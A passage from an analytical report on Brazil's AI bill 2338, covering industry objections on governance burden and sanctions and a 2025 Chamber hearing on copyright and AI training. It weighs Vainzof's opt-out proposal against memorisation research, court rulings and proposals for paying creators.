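The union confederations supported the original bill's penalties, which included fines of up to R$50 million and permanent suspension of the activity, and called for strict enforcement. The Senate kept a separate power to punish in the bill. Brasil de Fato reported that the SIA has "full" authority to impose sanctions in economic activities with no regulator of their own.

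### The governance burden

The fifth objection drew the most support from outside business. The associations listed the preliminary assessment, the duties for high-risk systems and the algorithmic impact assessment, and argued that firms already did similar work for the ANPD, the central bank and the health regulator Anvisa. Kaufman agreed that the duties were too complex and costly, and added that the law might concentrate the market because large companies could absorb the costs more easily. The draft had special treatment for small firms, but she thought it needed more care.

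The 24 associations wanted a flexible law that let regulators choose suitable measures for each use. Seven weeks later one of them, camara-e.net, complained that the text was generic and left critical questions to the government. A law cannot easily meet both demands, because someone else must settle the details it leaves out.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its allies thought the April draft had already given business too much. They wrote that dropping the fixed high-risk list suspended duties that companies found onerous, at the public's expense. Their example was health care, where the draft treated applications as potentially high-risk only if they threatened someone's physical integrity. Yet an automated formula that calculated Black patients' kidney function differently had kept them at the bottom of transplant lists for years. A firm might have described that formula as routine administration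 and avoided an impact assessment.

CGI.br addressed the compliance burden again in March 2026, in a note on the Senate's text. It supported lighter duties for small firms but objected to making the preliminary assessment optional. It argued that firms must manage their own risks under risk-based regulation, so excusing them from identifying those risks makes no sense. The assessment could be as simple as comparing a system with the lists in the law. CGI.br wanted to make it compulsory and let regulators simplify it further for small companies and low-impact systems. This would address much of the objection about cost, though the full impact assessment for high-risk systems would remain expensive.

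### The five demands and the Senate's text

The approved text resembles what the associations wanted on several points, but that does not show that their letter caused the changes. Kaufman separately asked for some of the same things. Other companies were also lobbying, and Núcleo Jornalismo's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* reports that private-sector pressure drove several revisions. In December 2024, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do PL 2338* backed Gomes's final report but accused both traditional industry and the large platforms of trying to weaken it.

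Almeida's thanks to Gomes are the closest thing to direct evidence of influence, since ABES had signed the letter. But they concern only liability, and he did not mention the letter. Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules* describes the result differently, listing greater corporate liability among the approved bill's provisions. That investigation counted at least 83 visits to the Chamber by technology companies' lobbyists in 2025, after the Senate had voted, and did not examine the federations.

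| Demand in May 2024 | Outcome in the Senate | Match |
|---|---|---|
| No dominant central authority | The ANPD coordinates the SIA, but sector agencies keep the main role (CGI.br, Brasil de Fato) | Partial |
| No new liability regime | Gomes had left liability to existing laws by June 2024 (Senado Federal), but Aos Fatos describes the approved bill as increasing it | Probably close |
| No new rights covering every system | Rights remain, with only a few simple ones for most lower-risk systems (CGI.br) | Partial |
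| No new sanctions | The SIA can punish firms in activities without a regulator (Brasil de Fato) | None |
| A lighter governance burden | The preliminary assessment is optional and small firms get simpler rules, but high-risk systems keep specific duties (CGI.br) | Partial |

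## Copyright and AI training: the 2025 presentation to the Chamber of Deputies

At a hearing on 9 September 2025, Vainzof, speaking for FecomercioSP, asked deputies to change the copyright section of the Senate's text of Bill 2338. *Agenda do Congresso Nacional* (2025), a bulletin from the electronics industry association Abinee, lists five other guests, including the director of a music rights society and two copyright specialists.

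### What the Senate's text requires

The section runs from article 62 to article 66, according to IAB's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), an opinion from the Brazilian lawyers' institute. Its main rules are:

- **Summaries:** Developers must publish summaries of the protected material they use.
- **Research exception:** Scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries may mine text and data (analyse large collections automatically) to research and develop AI. Schirru, in *Audiência Pública*, quotes the conditions: lawful access, no commercial purpose, no more use than the goal requires and no harm to the holders' economic interests.
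- **Opt-out:** Rights holders can refuse to let developers use their works.
- **Payment:** Anyone else who uses protected content to mine data or to train or develop an AI system must pay the rights holders.

A university that lawfully obtains a collection of novels for non-commercial AI research could therefore use it for free. A company training a commercial chatbot on the same novels would have to pay and leave out any novel whose rights holder had refused.

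Business groups tried to stop these rules before the Senate voted. In Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), a note of 3 December 2024, associations from software, farming and other sectors called the rules the strictest in the world. They asked senators to remove them or declare training lawful unless a rights holder opted out. ABES and camara-e.net signed the note, but FecomercioSP, Fiesp and Vainzof did not.

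### Vainzof's argument

Vainzof began his slides for the hearing, *IA generativa e direitos autorais*, by accepting that human creativity must be preserved, rewarded and paid for. He then warned that strict rules on training would impose costs that start-ups could not afford, which would help the largest technology companies. He also warned that AI centres would move to more permissive countries, models would be less accurate because they had less data, and open research would suffer.

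His case for what he called "fair training" rests on a description of the technology:

1. A developer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. "King" ends up close to "queen" and far from "banana".
2. The model learns statistical relations between tokens and does not keep each work. It may memorise some passages, but on a small scale and mostly from rare content.
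3. Each work's influence dissolves in the mass of data, so nobody can trace its contribution or link a particular input to an output.
4. Training is therefore unlike using an individual song, article or book, and the law should look for infringement in what the system produces.

He proposed letting developers train on data publicly available on the internet unless the rights holder had opted out. Holders who opted out could negotiate a paid licence with a developer or through a database. Developers who used protected content would publish summaries of the types of material. His proposal was more accommodating on disclosure than the 2024 business note, which had criticised having to disclose training datasets.

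Vainzof's preference for an opt-out was common in the industry. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça, 2025) found that payment for training was among the most heated disputes at the Chamber's hearings. Most technology companies argued that licensing everything in advance was unworkable. They favoured an electronic opt-out, with any payment focused on outputs or organised collectively.

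### Can a model store a whole book?

As technical evidence, Vainzof cited *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a study in which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Vainzof concluded that a model can store some exact fragments but not whole books.

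That does not follow from the figure. A single parameter holds less than one letter of plain text, but a model has billions of them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the sum is:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

A 100,000-word book takes up roughly 0.6 megabytes as plain text, so 3.6 gigabytes can hold about 6,000 books, even without compression.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts a model's storage capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on earlier research, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits in its own tests. Even the lowest figure leaves room for about 1,300 books. These calculations apply results from small models to a much larger one, which also needs capacity for grammar, facts and everything else it learns. Capacity alone therefore does not rule out storing whole books, but the calculations do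 not show that a model actually stores thousands of them.

The evidence better supports what Vainzof said about the typical work. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times the capacity calculated above, so a model of that size cannot memorise most of its training text. In experiments on real text, they also found that once the dataset was large enough and free of duplicates, models reproduced training passages no more often than passages outside the training data. They attributed the remaining matches to generalisation, meaning that the models had learned patterns that let them predict the text.

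Famous books are more prone to memorisation, probably because so many copies and quotations of them circulate online. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that researchers extracted very large amounts of text from Meta's Llama 3 models, including text from popular books still in copyright by authors such as J. K. Rowling and George R. R. Martin. They also reconstructed one highly memorised book. This contradicts Vainzof's statement that memorisation mostly affects rare content.

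*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found the same problem in commercial systems. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, when Vainzof spoke, researchers tried to extract thirteen books from four models. They recovered four whole books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study mostly reports the most successful run for each model and book, so it does not show how often an ordinary user would receive long passages. But a model cannot produce an entire novel word for word just from learning how English works, so at least some models had stored whole books.

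### Copies made before training

On 3 August 2026, Marcos Alves de Souza, the Culture Ministry's copyright secretary, told Congress's communication council, an advisory body on the media, that even if a model memorised nothing, its developer would still have copied works to train it. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026) records his argument that mining a work, turning it into tokens and adding it to a database each infringe the holder's exclusive rights. He counted at least seven breaches of copyright law for every work and use.

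His claim that developers must have broken technical locks because they had scraped the whole internet goes too far, since many web pages have no such locks. His point about copying is stronger, since Sérgio Branco of ITS Rio, who criticised the bill's payment rule at the same debate, agreed that current Brazilian law contains no permission to train AI on protected works.

The American ruling that Vainzof quoted also distinguishes training from how a developer gets its copies. A federal judge in California compared training Anthropic's Claude to people reading texts and then writing new ones, and called it "unthinkable" to charge people each time they read or remembered a book. Vainzof told the deputies that the judge had still found it unlawful to download pirated books and keep them in a permanent library. His slides do not mention the settlement, filed four days before the hearing, in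 which Anthropic agreed to pay at least US$1.5 billion over the pirated copies.

The piracy finding exposes a gap in Vainzof's proposal to allow training on "publicly available" data, because pirated books can be publicly available too. The bill's research exception requires lawful access, a term Branco asked Congress to define. Vainzof's list of proposals does not include this requirement, and checking only outputs would not catch a developer that trained on pirated books without reproducing them.

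European courts later reached different conclusions about whether models store works. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that an image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the images used to train it. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in a model were reproductions. Marcos Souza told the communication council that GEMA, a German music rights society, had since won another case in Munich, against the music generator Suno. None of these rulings binds Brazilian courts.

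For Brazil, Vainzof relied on a three-part test: the use must be a special case, must not interfere with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not cause the author unjustified harm. The second part is difficult for him because a market in licences already exists. The newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* has licensed material to OpenAI, and its rival *Folha de S.Paulo* settled a lawsuit against the company. Souza overstated the case by treating that settlement as an admission of guilt, since companies also settle to avoid costs and uncertainty. But developers do sometimes pay for such material, and a rule making it free by default could reduce those sales.

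### What if a rights holder does nothing?

The Senate's text and Vainzof's proposal both include an opt-out and summaries. They differ mainly over works whose owners have not opted out. Groups from music, film, publishing, drama and journalism had asked for a third approach, in which developers would obtain permission before using any protected work, in a letter of 8 April 2024 published by the record industry association Pro-Música Brasil (2024).

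| Proposal | Holder does nothing | Holder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Senate text | Commercial developers may train on the work but must pay | Developers must leave the work out |
| Vainzof | Developers may train on publicly available works for free | Developers must leave the work out or negotiate a licence |
| Creators' letter | Developers may not train on the work | Developers may not train on the work |

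An illustrator who posts drawings online and has never heard of an opt-out would be paid under the Senate's text, at least in principle. She would receive nothing under Vainzof's proposal, and under the creators' letter a developer would have to ask her permission first.

Pro-Música Brasil (2024) later wrote that Senator Gomes had accepted the letter's suggestions. The approved text adopted only some of them. It gives creators payment and a right to refuse, but does not require developers to ask permission first.

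Opt-outs also have problems in practice. Souza told the council that European publishers who refused to let AI use their content had disappeared from search rankings. In an inquiry by Brazil's competition authority into Google, every news outlet that gave evidence said it could not opt out. The government therefore wants the Chamber to require technical tools for opting out and to ban retaliation in search rankings.

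If Vainzof is right that a work's influence dissolves during training, an author who opts out later cannot easily have it removed from the finished model. If he is also right that each work contributes almost nothing, a developer has little reason to pay one author who opts out, because it can use other works. Owners of large catalogues have more bargaining power. Schirru told the council that most existing licences are between large AI companies and large media groups.

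The summaries might not help much either. Vainzof would require them to list only the types of material used, so a novelist could learn that a model was trained on fiction without learning whether it was trained on her books. Branco wanted developers to identify the databases they used, but he thought they couldn't list every work because many works, such as photographs, have no title.

### Who would pay, and who would receive the money?

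In their letter, the creators asked for consent, control and payment. They argued that developers were taking protected works without permission as their main input, and that this devalued the originals. They opposed any exception for commercial training and wanted developers to bear strict liability and the burden of proof.

Vainzof's objection that nobody can trace one work's contribution does not defeat the demand for payment, because under the Senate's text a developer owes payment for using a work in training, whatever the model later produces. The developer therefore only needs to know which works it used. Marina Pita, from the presidency's communication secretariat, proposed collective management, in which an association collects the fees and divides them among its members. She pointed out that streaming services already distribute royalties through complex systems. Those services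 can count plays, but an AI developer would need another basis for dividing the money, such as each rights holder's share of the training material.

A better objection is that the bill pays rights holders, and many authors have transferred their rights to publishers or producers. In *Inteligência Artificial e Direitos Autorais*, slides for the same hearing as Vainzof's, the copyright scholar Allan Rocha de Souza (2025) argued that the Senate's text protected companies and collecting societies without guaranteeing anything to artists. He wanted payments to go only to authors and artists, regardless of their contracts. The government's similar but less strict proposal would give individual rights holders a right to payment that they could not waive or transfer.

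Allan Souza shared Vainzof's worry that the bill would favour large companies over start-ups, but he did not think this justified letting developers train on copyrighted works for free. He proposed exempting new firms below a certain revenue or number of users, and charging only for generative AI that can replace human work. Schirru noted that other parts of the bill have lighter rules for small firms, while the copyright section does not. An exemption would address much of Vainzof's concern about costs while still requiring the largest developers to pay.

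His warning that developers would leave Brazil is harder to answer. Branco explained that under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors must generally rely on the law of the country where they seek protection. A company could train its model where training is free and then offer it to Brazilians, leaving Brazil with neither the payments nor the AI industry. The government would charge for any system on the Brazilian market, wherever it was trained, which would remove much of the incentive to leave. Branco thought this might conflict with international law and would still favour companies rich enough to buy licences.

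Schirru suggested a levy on large generative AI companies that would not depend on the use of particular works. It would fund public AI research, cultural projects and a basic income for creative workers. A levy would avoid the need to trace which works were used or establish where training took place. Pita objected that copyright is a private right, so companies that paid the levy could still face lawsuits from rights holders. Carla Egydio, who represents journalism organisations on the council, supported a levy for journalism but said it could not be part of this bill.

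Neither the Senate's rule on payment for training nor Vainzof's focus on infringing outputs fully addresses journalism's losses. Souza, the copyright secretary, cited a study published by the European Parliament in which the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 56% in 2024 to almost 69% in May 2025. Readers were getting their answers from Google's AI summaries instead of visiting news sites. Copyright does not protect facts, as Branco pointed out, so a newspaper can lose readers to a summary that does not infringe its copyright.

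In July 2026, IAB reported that the Chamber might delete the copyright section. Deletion was the first request in the 2024 business note, but it would not give developers the permission Vainzof wanted. Existing copyright law would still apply, and Brazilian courts would have to decide whether it allows training.
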